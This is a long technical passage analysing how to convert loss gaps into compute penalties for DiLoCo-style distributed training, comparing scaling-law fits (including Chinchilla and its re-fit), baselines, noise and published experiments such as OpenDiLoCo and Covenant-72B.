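The extra penalty comes from error in the fitted curve, not from distributed training. The curve gives a loss of 2.314 for the data-parallel model with 2.4 billion parameters, but the real model reached 2.326. The shortcut counts this half-percent difference as part of DiLoCo's penalty. Errors of this size are normal. When Charles and colleagues fitted power laws to their DiLoCo results for the smaller models and predicted the 2.4-billion losses, the average error was about 1.2%. Raising 1.012 to the power 21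 gives a factor of about 1.3 in compute, which is as large as the penalty in question.

Using fitted curves for both methods errs in the other direction. Dividing the separate power law for eight copies by the one for data-parallel training gives a penalty of about 1.2 at 2.4 billion parameters. The interpolation in the previous section used only the two nearest data-parallel runs. The line between them is a little flatter than the whole curve and gives 1.26. Interpolation is probably the safest method when there are baseline runs close by, since it assumes least about the shape of the curve.

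The formula C = 6ND adds little error. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted operations layer by layer for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Most of that error cancels in a ratio between two runs of similar size.

### A floor under the loss

A plain power law implies that a big enough run could bring the loss as close to zero as anyone likes. That can't be right for text, because nobody can always know which word comes next. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore added a constant. Their formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, is

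L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They fitted it to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the loss of an ideal predictor. A value of 1.69 means that even this predictor would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 18%. The term with N is the loss due to the limited size of the model, and the term with D is the loss due to limited training.

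To invert this formula, work with the distance to the floor, L − E. Halving the term with N takes a model 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times larger. Halving the term with D takes 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to N × D, so halving the whole distance takes 7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 91 times the compute. For any other factor, the exponent is 1/α + 1/β = 2.94 + 3.57 = 6.51, and

penalty = [(L_dist − E) / (L_single − E)]^6.51

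This assumes that the single-site developer divides compute between parameters and tokens optimally for each budget. Using a fixed 20 tokens per parameter instead changes the results below by at most 2%.

At 2.4 billion parameters, the distances to the floor are 2.351 − 1.69 = 0.661 and 2.326 − 1.69 = 0.636. Their ratio of 1.039 gives a penalty of 1.29, close to the 1.25 from the plain power law. At 35 million parameters, the distances are 1.931 and 1.795, and the penalty is 1.61, well below the earlier 2.2.

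With the floor, the penalty for eight copies also shrinks more slowly as models grow. From 550 million to 2.4 billion parameters, it falls from 1.35 to 1.29, compared with 1.42 to 1.25 under the plain power law. Both calculations use the same losses, so part of DiLoCo's apparent improvement with scale depends on the curve used to convert those losses into compute penalties.

### Why the same gap costs more for a better model

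Under the plain power law, making up a 1% loss gap takes 23% more compute at any loss. With a floor, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the distance to the floor, so the extra compute depends on the gap as a fraction of that distance, not of the loss itself. The table shows the extra compute needed to make up a 1% gap at four losses on the Chinchilla curve.

| Single-site loss | Distance to the floor | Compute at which the curve reaches it | Penalty for a 1% gap |
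|---|---|---|---|
| 3.485 | 1.795 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.13 |
| 2.326 | 0.636 | 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.26 |
| 2.00 | 0.31 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.50 |
| 1.84 | 0.15 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.12 |

At a loss of 2.00, a 1% gap is 0.02, which is 6.5% of the remaining distance to the irreducible loss. At 1.84, it is 0.0184, which is 12% of the remaining distance and more than doubling compute can remove. The bottom row is a run just above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If eight sites did a run of that size and the loss was 1% too high, their effective compute would be less than half of what they used under the Chinchilla curve, compared with about four fifths under the plain power law.

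In the sweep, the gap shrank as models grew, so it may not stay at 1%. A smaller gap lowers the compute penalty, which at least partly offsets the rise in compute needed per percent of loss.

### Re-fitting the Chinchilla law

The floor of 1.69 is extrapolated from a fitted curve, which levels off at that value far beyond the runs used to fit it. Other researchers have got different values from the same runs.

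Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original runs from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They excluded five outliers, refitted the same formula and got E = 1.8172, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, with standard errors of 0.03 for E and 0.02 for both α and β.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement to two mistakes in the original work. The fitting software stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team later confirmed. The published constants were also rounded too far. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the token term about 13% too large for a run of 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that the original paper's confidence interval for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens was implausibly narrow, since an interval that narrow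 would require about 600,000 training runs.

The penalty depends only on E, α and β, because A and B cancel. Undoing the rounding therefore changes almost nothing, and the two worked cases stay at 1.28 and 1.60. The re-fit has a larger effect because its exponent is 1/0.3478 + 1/0.3658 = 5.61 and its floor, E, is higher. With it, the penalty for eight copies becomes 1.31 at 2.4 billion parameters and 1.55 at 35 million.

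The two versions differ more near the floor. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the published constants give a loss of 1.85 and a penalty of 2.1 for a 1% gap, while the re-fit gives a loss of 1.91 and a penalty of 2.8. The difference is much larger at a fixed loss than at fixed compute. At a loss of 1.84, the re-fitted curve is only 0.023 above its floor, which is less than the floor's standard error. A 1% gap there has a penalty of about 28, and the curve needs 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP to reach that loss. Combining a loss from one version of the law with a floor from another can therefore produce almost any penalty.

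Even with the re-fit, the uncertainty in the floor is considerable. At a loss of 2.00, the penalty for a 1% gap is 1.79. Moving the floor down or up by one standard error, and leaving the exponents alone, gives 1.66 or 1.99. (That probably overstates the range a little, since in a real fit the exponents would shift to compensate.)

Some of this ambiguity would remain even with perfect fitting software. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published collections of training runs, including the Chinchilla runs, using the standard procedure. It then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run. For the same target loss, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in compute by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. The standard procedure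 also missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180% of the fitting error.

Errors in the fitted curve affect a compute penalty less than they affect a forecast. If the curve puts every loss at 100 times too much compute, the error cancels, because the penalty is a ratio of two compute values from the same curve. The remaining error is in the slope between the two losses, which lie close together. That slope is still sensitive to the choice of floor when the losses are near it.

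The formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version that raises the sum of the two shrinking terms to a further power, which also changes the exponent in the penalty. In one test, both forms were fitted to only part of a grid of runs and then used to predict runs far outside it. The error score was 9.8 for the Chinchilla form and 1.6 for the new one. When the fit used the full grid, the scores were 2.5 and 2.3. Hoffmann and colleagues saw that curves fitted to their smallest models gave different projections from curves fitted to their largest, and left the matter for later work.

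Quoting a multiplier without its curve therefore leaves out information the reader needs, and such omissions seem to be common in scaling-law research. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that many omit details needed to reproduce the work, and that the choice of formula and fitting method can change the conclusions.

### Floors belong to their data

The calculations above also combine a floor of 1.69 from the Chinchilla runs with losses from the DiLoCo sweep, which used different text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on a mixture of 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% C4 and 10% news, with a little code and Wikipedia. Charles and colleagues trained and tested on C4 alone. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, so an ideal predictor would have a different loss on each dataset.

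The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, also matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 on a passage that one tokeniser cuts into 1,000 tokens, for a total of 2,000. If another tokeniser cuts the passage into 800 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has the same total but a loss of 2.50 per token. The floor rises in proportion, from 1.69 to 2.11, so a 1% gap still gives a penalty of 1.50. Using the old floor of 1.69 with the loss of 2.50 would give 1.22 instead. The plain power law avoids this problem because it uses only the ratio of two losses, and changing the tokeniser multiplies both by the same amount.

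The floor of 1.69 borrowed from Chinchilla fits the sweep's losses worse than no floor. Fitting the curve L = E + K / N^p, where E is the floor, to the seven data-parallel losses gives an average error of about 0.8% with E held at 1.69 and 0.4% with E set to zero. The best fit has a floor of about 0.9 and an average error of about 0.1%.

| Curve | Floor | Exponent in the penalty | Eight copies, 35 million | Eight copies, 2.4 billion | 1% gap at a loss of 2.00 |
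|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0 | 21.0 | 2.23 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Floor fitted to the sweep | 0.9 | 14.2 | 2.08 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Chinchilla, as published | 1.69 | 6.5 | 1.61 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Chinchilla, re-fitted | 1.82 | 5.6 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.79 |

At 2.4 billion parameters all four curves give a penalty between 1.25 and 1.31, so the choice of curve hardly matters there. At 35 million parameters the two curves based on the sweep give 2.1 to 2.2, and I see no good reason to prefer the 1.6 from other people's data. The column for a loss of 2.00 is harder to settle because none of the seven data-parallel models got that low, so each entry is an extrapolation. The floor of 0.9 comes from fitting three constants to only seven points, and it could easily move if the sweep included larger models.

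Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between model size and training tokens does seem to carry over between datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on C4 and on code, and found that the best model size grew as C^0.50 on C4 and C^0.53 on code, much the same as on their mixture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise concludes that the original advice holds up under various changes to the analysis. Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original constants imply about 70. These results support the token budgets in the DiLoCo sweep. They are not evidence that datasets share an irreducible loss, which can differ considerably between two datasets with the same best split.

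### How noise in the losses reaches the multiplier

Two training runs that differ only in random starting parameters and data order end with slightly different losses. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that each loss in the collections they studied comes from a single run, and that the usual fitting methods ignore this. Charles and colleagues do not report repeat runs either.

The penalty magnifies the noise by the same mechanism that magnifies the gap. On the plain power law, an error of 0.1% in one loss changes the penalty by 21 × 0.1% = 2.1%. On a curve with a floor, the factor of 21 becomes

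6.51 × L / (L − E)

for the published Chinchilla constants. That is 13 at a loss of 3.485, 24 at 2.326, 42 at 2.00 and 80 at 1.84. If the errors in the two losses are independent, they combine to √2 times the error from one.

How noisy the sweep is can be estimated roughly from the scatter of its data-parallel losses around the best smooth curve. Allowing for the three fitted constants, that scatter is about 0.14%. It includes the effect of a coarse tuning grid as well as of random seeds, and seven points are not many, but it gives an idea of the size. On the plain power law, noise of 0.14% in both losses makes the penalty uncertain by about 4%. At 2.4 billion parameters, the penalties with their uncertainties are then roughly:

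- eight copies: 1.20 to 1.30
- four copies: 1.01 to 1.10
- two copies: 0.93 to 1.01

The penalty for eight copies is clearly real. The penalty for four copies is less certain at this size, though the four-copy loss is above the baseline at all seven sizes, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The apparent gain from two copies could be noise.

The same noise makes the compute penalty more uncertain when a run's loss is near the floor. At a loss of 1.84 on the published Chinchilla curve, 0.14% noise in each loss makes the penalty uncertain by about 17%, not counting uncertainty in the floor.

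Repeating the runs would help slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. Cutting the uncertainty at 2.4 billion parameters from 4% to 1% would take about 17 runs of each method, which is feasible for small models but not for a run near a legal threshold.

Repeat runs would not remove every error. Taking the lowest loss from a tuning grid favours lucky runs, and DiLoCo's grid has an extra setting with five values, so DiLoCo has more chances to be lucky. This makes the penalties look less severe than they are, though the effect should be small. When the gap is small, as with two copies, all the curves agree and noise is the main source of error. When the gap is large or the loss is close to the floor, the choice of curve changes the penalty much more than noise does, and repeat runs can't show which curve is right.

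## Choosing and tuning the baseline

A compute penalty depends as much on the single-site baseline as on the distributed run. Under the plain power law, if the baseline's final loss is 1% higher than it could have been, the penalty shrinks by a factor of 1.23. An unsuitable learning rate or batch size can easily raise the loss by 1%, which is about the size of the gaps in the DiLoCo sweep.

### Four possible baselines

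Suppose eight sites train a model together with DiLoCo, each on its own batches of text. Researchers have compared such runs with four kinds of single-site run:

- One site alone takes as many steps as each of the eight sites did, on batches of the same size. It uses an eighth of the compute.
- Large-batch data-parallel training takes the same number of steps but processes all eight sites' text at each one. It uses the same compute as the distributed run.
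- Tuned data-parallel training also uses the same compute, but with whatever batch size and learning rate give the lowest loss. The best batch is usually smaller, so the run takes more steps.
- One-site DiLoCo trains a single copy of the model and adds DiLoCo's outer momentum step every H steps. It needs no links between sites.

The comparison with one site alone tells the owner of a small cluster whether joining others is worthwhile. The large-batch run suits a developer with a deadline, because a bigger batch lets more chips work at the same time. The multiplier, however, is defined by the least compute a single site needs, regardless of how long training takes, so the large-batch run is the right baseline only if no other batch size does better. Charles and colleagues found that the loss of data-parallel training rises quickly as the batch grows, while DiLoCo's hardly changes, so a large-batch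 baseline tends to overstate DiLoCo's efficiency.

### The first DiLoCo experiments

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues compared DiLoCo with three single-site runs, all training a 150-million-parameter model on C4 text. They trained one copy for 24,000 steps, gave that checkpoint to eight sites, and trained each site's copy for another 64,000 steps, merging every 500. The compute column counts only what each run used after the checkpoint.

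| Run | Compute | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site alone | 1x | 16.23 | 2.787 |
| Large-batch data-parallel | 8x | 15.30 | 2.728 |
| DiLoCo, eight sites | 8x | 15.02 | 2.709 |
| One site, original batch, eight times as many steps | 8x | 14.72 | 2.689 |

The DiLoCo paper's main claim, that DiLoCo does as well as synchronous training with 500 times less communication, is based on the large-batch row. The last row is the experiment's closest equivalent to a tuned data-parallel run. That run used the same compute as DiLoCo and reached a lower loss, but took eight times as long.

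The power law from the later Google sweep is a poor guide to the penalty here because that sweep gave every model 20 tokens per parameter. Even the smallest run in this table had about 300, and a small model at that stage gains little from further training. Interpolating between the two small-batch runs is safer. Eight times the compute lowered their loss by 0.098, and DiLoCo's loss is 79% of the way from the higher loss to the lower one. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss equally, a single site would match DiLoCo with 8^0.79 ≈ 5.2 times the compute of one site alone. DiLoCo used 8 times, so its penalty is about 1.5 and its multiplier about 0.65. If gains slow as training goes on, as they usually do, the single site would need less compute to match DiLoCo and the true penalty would be larger.

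In the large-batch row, enlarging the batch eightfold lowered the loss by only 0.059. At that rate, a single site would need a batch about 15 times the original to match DiLoCo, which gives a multiplier of about 1.9. The same distributed run therefore has a multiplier of 1.9 or 0.65, depending on how the single site used its compute.

The comparison with one site alone is even more generous to DiLoCo. Douillard and colleagues also varied the number of sites, keeping the number of steps per site the same. Perplexity was 15.18 with four sites, 15.02 with eight, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64, all better than the lone site's 16.23. But the 64 sites used 64 times the lone site's compute and did worse than the single site that used only eight times as much, which reached 14.72. Their compute penalty is therefore more than 8.

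### Nesov's objection

Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *INTELLECT-1 Release* (2024), a post by Matrice Jacobine on the forum LessWrong, argues that these experiments cannot show how efficiently DiLoCo uses compute. His argument concerns the point at which the runs branch:

1. After the checkpoint, the lone site trains for 64,000 more steps, up to step 88,000.
2. Eight sites use that much compute in 8,000 steps, so the equal-compute point on their curve is step 32,000.
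3. Perplexity jumps when the runs branch, and it keeps rising until about step 29,000 even for the lone site.
4. At step 32,000 the eight-site model has therefore barely begun to recover, and comparing it with the lone site's finished model is meaningless.

Douillard and colleagues' explanation of the jump supports him. They attribute it to the warm-up of the inner learning rate after the checkpoint, which they say helps in the end. Reading the curve at step 32,000 has another problem. The learning rate falls over the whole run, and a model usually improves a good deal as the rate falls. A run planned for 88,000 steps hasn't had that benefit at step 32,000, whereas a run planned to end there would have.

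Starting from random parameters instead of a checkpoint does not solve the problem. Douillard and colleagues also tried this with DiLoCo and lost only about 0.1 in perplexity, but they kept the number of steps per site fixed. The eight sites then used even more compute in total, and the single site still stopped too early for a comparison.

Nesov is right about the training curves, but he does not mention the run with eight times as many steps. That run allows a comparison of finished models at equal compute, and Douillard and colleagues cite it when they concede that distributing the work "reduces the FLOP and data efficiency of the model". The experiments can therefore yield a multiplier, but not a very trustworthy one. The 0.65 depends on interpolating across an eightfold range of compute. Douillard and colleagues also tuned only DiLoCo's outer optimiser and used the same inner learning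 rate for every run, including the large-batch baseline, which would probably have done better with a different one.

### OpenDiLoCo and the 20% question

*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), from the company Prime Intellect, repeated the experiment without a checkpoint, using a 150-million-parameter Llama model, whose design is closely related to the original architecture. A single site training alone reached a perplexity of 16.17, almost the same as the original 16.23. The large-batch baseline, however, reached 13.68, compared with 15.30 in the original, and DiLoCo reached 13.73. DiLoCo had beaten the large-batch run in the original experiment, but here it trailed very slightly, with a compute penalty of 3% to 5%. The large-batch run trained on about 30% more text than the original one because it started from scratch, but that seems too little to explain so large an improvement.

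They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters for 44,000 steps. DiLoCo ran across four sites with eight H100 chips each, merging first every 500 steps and then every 125. The weaker baseline was one site training alone, and the stronger was data-parallel training with four times the batch size. The last two columns convert each loss into a compute penalty against the stronger baseline, first with the power law from the Google sweep and then by interpolating between the two baselines.

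| Run | Compute | Perplexity | Loss | Penalty, power law | Penalty, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site alone | 1x | 11.85 | 2.472 | – | – |
| Data-parallel, fourfold batch | 4x | 10.52 | 2.353 | 1 | 1 |
| DiLoCo, H = 125 | 4x | 10.76 | 2.376 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 4x | 11.14 | 2.411 | 1.66 | 1.95 |

Prime Intellect's announcement, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), reports that the run with H = 125 "nearly matches" the stronger baseline at the same compute. Nesov concluded from the published training curves that the run needed 20% more compute to reach the same perplexity. The two statements are compatible because the losses differ by only 1%, but closing that gap takes about 20% more compute. Nesov's figure gives DiLoCo a multiplier of about 0.8 in this experiment.

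A penalty of 1.2 is probably an underestimate. Reading it from training curves compares DiLoCo's final model with a baseline that is still training. A shorter baseline run whose learning rate was scheduled to fall by the end would probably have matched DiLoCo with less compute than the curve suggests. The stronger baseline also used large batches of about 8 million tokens per step, and smaller batches with more steps might well have given a lower loss. Jaghouar and colleagues adopted the learning rate of an existing model, TinyLlama, and report no search for a better one.

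The interval between merges matters at least as much as the baseline. Jaghouar and colleagues merged every 500 steps (H = 500) in their demonstration across Canada, Finland and two American states. The sites trained for 67.5 minutes between merges and exchanged updates for about 5, so utilisation was about 93%, not counting the time the fastest site spent waiting for the others. With a penalty of 1.66, they gained effective compute at about 0.56 of the peak rate. Merging every 125 steps would have lowered utilisation to about 77%, since the 5-minute exchange would have followed 17 minutes of training. But the penalty would have been 1.22 and the rate about 0.63 of the peak, so the run would have trained a better model in the same time.

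Prime Intellect suggests that the H = 500 run might have caught up with the baseline if it had continued to 88,000 steps, because its progress improved late in training. This is plausible but untested, though the smaller model gives it some support. With eight sites, that model was clearly behind a data-parallel run with the same compute after 44,000 steps, and it matched the large-batch baseline only at the very end of 88,000.

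### Where the gain from outer momentum belongs

Charles and colleagues tuned their data-parallel baseline much more thoroughly, and they also tuned one-site DiLoCo. One-site DiLoCo's loss was 0.1% lower than data-parallel training's at 35 million parameters and 0.4% lower at 2.4 billion. Under the power law, a 0.4% difference in loss corresponds to about 9% of the compute. Using one-site DiLoCo as the baseline therefore raises every penalty. The table uses a separate power law fitted to each baseline's losses, and the fits have nearly the same slope.

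| Parameters | Four copies, against data-parallel | Four copies, against one-site DiLoCo | Eight copies, against data-parallel | Eight copies, against one-site DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.51 | 1.53 | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| 550 million | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

At 2.4 billion parameters, using one-site DiLoCo as the baseline raises the penalty for eight copies from 1.25 to 1.35 and turns an apparent 3% gain for two copies into a loss of about 5%. The penalties also fall more slowly as models get larger, because the advantage of one-site DiLoCo grows.

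The argument for the stricter baseline is that the gain does not require several sites. In *SNOO*, Kallusky, Rao and colleagues (2025) varied the number of sites and found that DiLoCo did best with one. They traced most of the benefit to applying Nesterov momentum to the change in parameters accumulated over many steps, and turned this into an ordinary optimiser, the Step-K Nesterov Outer Optimizer (SNOO). It needs memory for two extra copies of the parameters and almost no extra arithmetic.

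There is also a case for a baseline without outer momentum, since most existing models were trained without it. A regulator who wants to match a distributed run to an equivalent known model should use a baseline trained as the known models were, which for much of the past decade meant data-parallel training with AdamW. The thresholds in current laws also count FLOP without adjusting for a better optimiser. On this view, the gain from outer momentum should count as part of a distributed developer's effective compute.

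Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. A baseline for measuring the effective compute lost to slow links should include every technique that the distributed run uses and a single site could also use, so one-site DiLoCo is the right choice. When the goal is to equate a distributed run with an existing model, the baseline should use that model's own training method.

The effect of the baseline choice depends on the size of the gain from outer momentum, and the two teams disagree about it. Charles and colleagues' losses imply that outer momentum saves 8% to 9% of the compute for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Kallusky and colleagues, also training on C4, estimated a gain of 1.4x for their smallest models and 1.69x at 1 billion parameters. In Meta's production system, with runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, they estimated 1.5x to 2.5x. If the production estimates are right,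 a distributed run that matched AdamW would have a multiplier of 0.4 to 0.67 against the best single-site run.

### Unequal tuning

Part of the disagreement may come from how each team tuned its optimisers. In their C4 experiments, Kallusky and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for SNOO at each of four model sizes. For AdamW they swept the learning rate, found one value that was near the best at every size, and used it throughout. They also fixed the batch at about 524,000 tokens for both optimisers, which may have put AdamW at a disadvantage. Charles and colleagues found that one-site DiLoCo tolerates large batches much better than data-parallel training, and in their sweep each method could use its best batch size.

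The conversion to compute in that experiment is also shaky. Kallusky and colleagues fitted a curve with three constants, including an irreducible loss, to four model sizes, and they warn that a fit to so few points can be unreliable. A direct comparison at 300 million parameters gives a smaller gain of 1.28x, since SNOO reached AdamW's final loss in 78% of the steps. Unequal tuning can't explain everything, though, because they still measured a clear gain in the production experiments, where they tuned both optimisers extensively. They computed that gain from the loss on modified benchmark questions instead of ordinary text.

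Tuning sweeps took too much compute above 2.4 billion parameters, so Charles and colleagues predicted good settings for their 4- and 10-billion-parameter models from the smaller ones. They tried fitting a separate formula for each number of model copies and fitting a single formula for all of them. Only the separate formula applied to data-parallel training, which has no number of copies to vary.

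| Run, 10 billion parameters | Settings from separate formulas | Settings from the single formula |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 2.090 | – |
| One-site DiLoCo | 2.103 | 2.086 |
| DiLoCo, two copies | 2.083 | 2.086 |
| DiLoCo, four copies | 2.098 | 2.096 |

Changing the formula moved the loss of one-site DiLoCo by 0.8%, which is equivalent to about 18% of the compute under the power law. That is more than the difference between data-parallel training and any DiLoCo run that used the single formula. With settings from the separate formula, one-site DiLoCo had a higher loss than data-parallel training at both sizes, so its advantage at almost every size depends partly on which settings are compared. Charles and colleagues write that two copies beat one copy under either formula, but in their results with the single formula, one copy had a loss 0.001 lower at 4 billion parameters and the two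 tied at 10 billion.

### Muon and other optimisers

Many developers have begun to replace AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix of updates to have roughly the same size in every direction. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies DiLoCo with Muon as the inner optimiser, which each site uses to train between merges. In slides on the work, Thérien and colleagues call the loss of quality as sites are added DiLoCo's "biggest problem". The paper's conference summary reports better models than DiLoCo's across a range of sizes, and describes Muon's updates as more consistent from site to site.

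If that result holds, distributed training needs less compute, but the baseline has to change too. Suppose that on a single site, AdamW needs 1.5 times as much compute as Muon to reach a given loss, and that spreading the Muon run over eight sites raises the compute it needs by a factor of 1.3. Measured against single-site AdamW, the distributed run would have a multiplier of 1.5 / 1.3 ≈ 1.15, as if the slow links had helped. Measured against single-site Muon, its multiplier would be 1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.77. Plain Muon may not be the best single-site baseline either, since Kallusky and colleagues propose adding SNOO to Muon as well as to AdamW.

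The choice of outer optimiser can matter even more. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) introduces IsoLoCo, which evens out the updates before applying Nesterov momentum. Replacing IsoLoCo with a step modelled on Muon raised the loss by 3.4%, even though both runs used the same slow links. Under the power law, that is about a factor of two in compute, which is more than the entire penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters. A poor outer step therefore leads to an overestimate of the penalty for distance, just as a poor baseline leads to an underestimate.

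### Covenant-72B and older models

Nobody has published a matched single-site run near the scale that treaty proposals address, so developers compare their distributed models with whatever comparable models exist. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded contributions. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each merge, which happened every 30 steps. They sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers, in compressed form, and kept utilisation at about 94.5%.

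Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models trained in ordinary data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama-2-70B. The compute figures below are calculated as 6ND, and the average covers all seven multiple-choice tests in their comparison.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
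| Compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average of seven tests | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly equals K2 on average and scores two points below Llama-2-70B, which had 1.75 times as much compute. Treating the K2 result as a tie would give a multiplier of about 1.14, and the MMLU scores alone would give at least 1.75 against Llama-2-70B, but slow links can't be the cause of either multiplier.

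Better data is a more likely explanation. Most of Covenant-72B's text came from DCLM, a filtered web collection that did not exist when Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023. The model was about three points behind both rivals on MMLU until the last 14 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the total, when Lidin and colleagues switched to a richer mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic text. The switch raised its MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, which put it ahead, and slightly lowered its scores on HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy. A single-site developer could use the same mixture.

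Llama 2's age also matters. Ho and colleagues estimated that, up to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. If that pace continued, the requirement would fall roughly 13-fold in two and a half years, and the best single-site methods of 2026 could match Llama-2-70B with about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B's multiplier against such a run would be about 0.13, even ignoring its two-point shortfall. The real figure is probably much higher, because an openly documented Llama-style recipe is unlikely to include all of that progress. Still, the range from 0.13 to 1.75 is so wide that the comparison hardly constrains the multiplier.

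Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled". They attribute the lower scores to differences in data and training recipes rather than to the network, but those differences could also explain the higher scores. They also mention that their method improved on AdamW for some of these tests in much smaller experiments with the same data. That comparison is better controlled, but its baseline is still AdamW without outer momentum.

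About 17 contributors at a time, on ordinary internet links, trained Covenant-72B, which performs about as well on these tests as a leading open model of 2023. The run used almost 5 × 10²³ FLOP and reached a useful level despite infrequent merging and heavy compression, although the team had to reduce the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled after about 110,000 steps. To learn how much extra compute the slow links required, someone would have to train the same model on the same text in one data centre, with settings chosen just as carefully. At full size, that run would use about as much compute as the original.

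## Token budgets, batch size and training length

A single-site baseline can match a distributed run in tokens, steps, running time or hardware. Two runs of the same model use the same FLOP only if they process the same number of tokens, because C = 6ND. The token budget is the batch size times the number of steps, so researchers who fix the budget still have to choose how to split it between the two.

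### Equal steps, equal tokens and equal time

In the 2023 DiLoCo experiment, each site processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, or about 524,000 tokens. Over 64,000 steps, one site processes 34 billion tokens and eight sites process 268 billion. A comparison at equal steps gives the distributed run eight times the tokens and compute. The table compares DiLoCo's loss of 2.709 with three single-site runs, using the interpolations from the previous section.

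| What the single site matches | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Tokens | Loss | DiLoCo's apparent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and batch per site | 0.5 million | 64,000 | 34 billion | 2.787 | 5.2 |
| Steps and tokens | 4.2 million | 64,000 | 268 billion | 2.728 | 1.9 |
| Tokens only | 0.5 million | 512,000 | 268 billion | 2.689 | 0.65 |

The 5.2 would be a real multiplier only if the eight sites together had used no more compute than one site. They used eight times as much, so the multiplier is 5.2 divided by eight, which is the 0.65 in the last row. The middle run matches DiLoCo in tokens, steps and chips, and also in time if the links cause no delay, but matching all of these forces the single site to use a batch size that doesn't suit it.

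Adding sites can seem to help or hurt, depending on what is held fixed. Douillard and colleagues fixed the batch per site, and loss mostly fell as they added sites. Charles and colleagues fixed the total number of tokens, and beyond one copy, loss rose each time the number of copies doubled. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) derives both trends for a simplified DiLoCo that uses plain gradient descent. In that setting, adding sites always helps if the batch per site is fixed, but several sites produce noisier updates than one if the total batch is fixed.

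Comparisons at equal time depend on how much hardware each run gets. Charles and colleagues estimated running times with a model in which the number of chips grows in proportion to the global batch, so a run with four times the batch has four times the chips and finishes its calculations in a quarter of the time. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches and was faster in almost all settings, even over links of 400 gigabits per second. Part of that speed comes from using more chips at once, which doesn't change the total FLOPs.

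Google's scavenging experiment kept FLOP and tokens equal and let only time vary. When the researchers occasionally added a quarter more chips, the data-parallel run took 7% longer, because moving the model to the new chips and sending gradients over longer distances added more time than the extra chips saved. Its average text score changed little, from 60.1 to 60.5.

### Batch size

As the batch grew in the sweep by Charles and colleagues, data-parallel training fell behind DiLoCo with two and four copies and eventually behind DiLoCo with eight. Their fitted formulas give the best global batch for each method, and at 2.4 billion parameters the ratios to the data-parallel batch are:

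| Method | Best global batch, relative to data-parallel |
|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 1 |
| DiLoCo, one copy | 1.7 |
| DiLoCo, two copies | 2.4 |
| DiLoCo, four copies | 3.3 |
| DiLoCo, eight copies | 3.5 |

In a single formula for all the DiLoCo runs, the best global batch grows as M^0.34, where M is the number of copies. Eight copies therefore work best with about twice the global batch of one copy, so each processes about a quarter of the tokens per step that a lone copy would. The formulas are approximate, and when Charles and colleagues used the smaller models to predict the best batch at 2.4 billion parameters, their predictions were off by about 20% on average.

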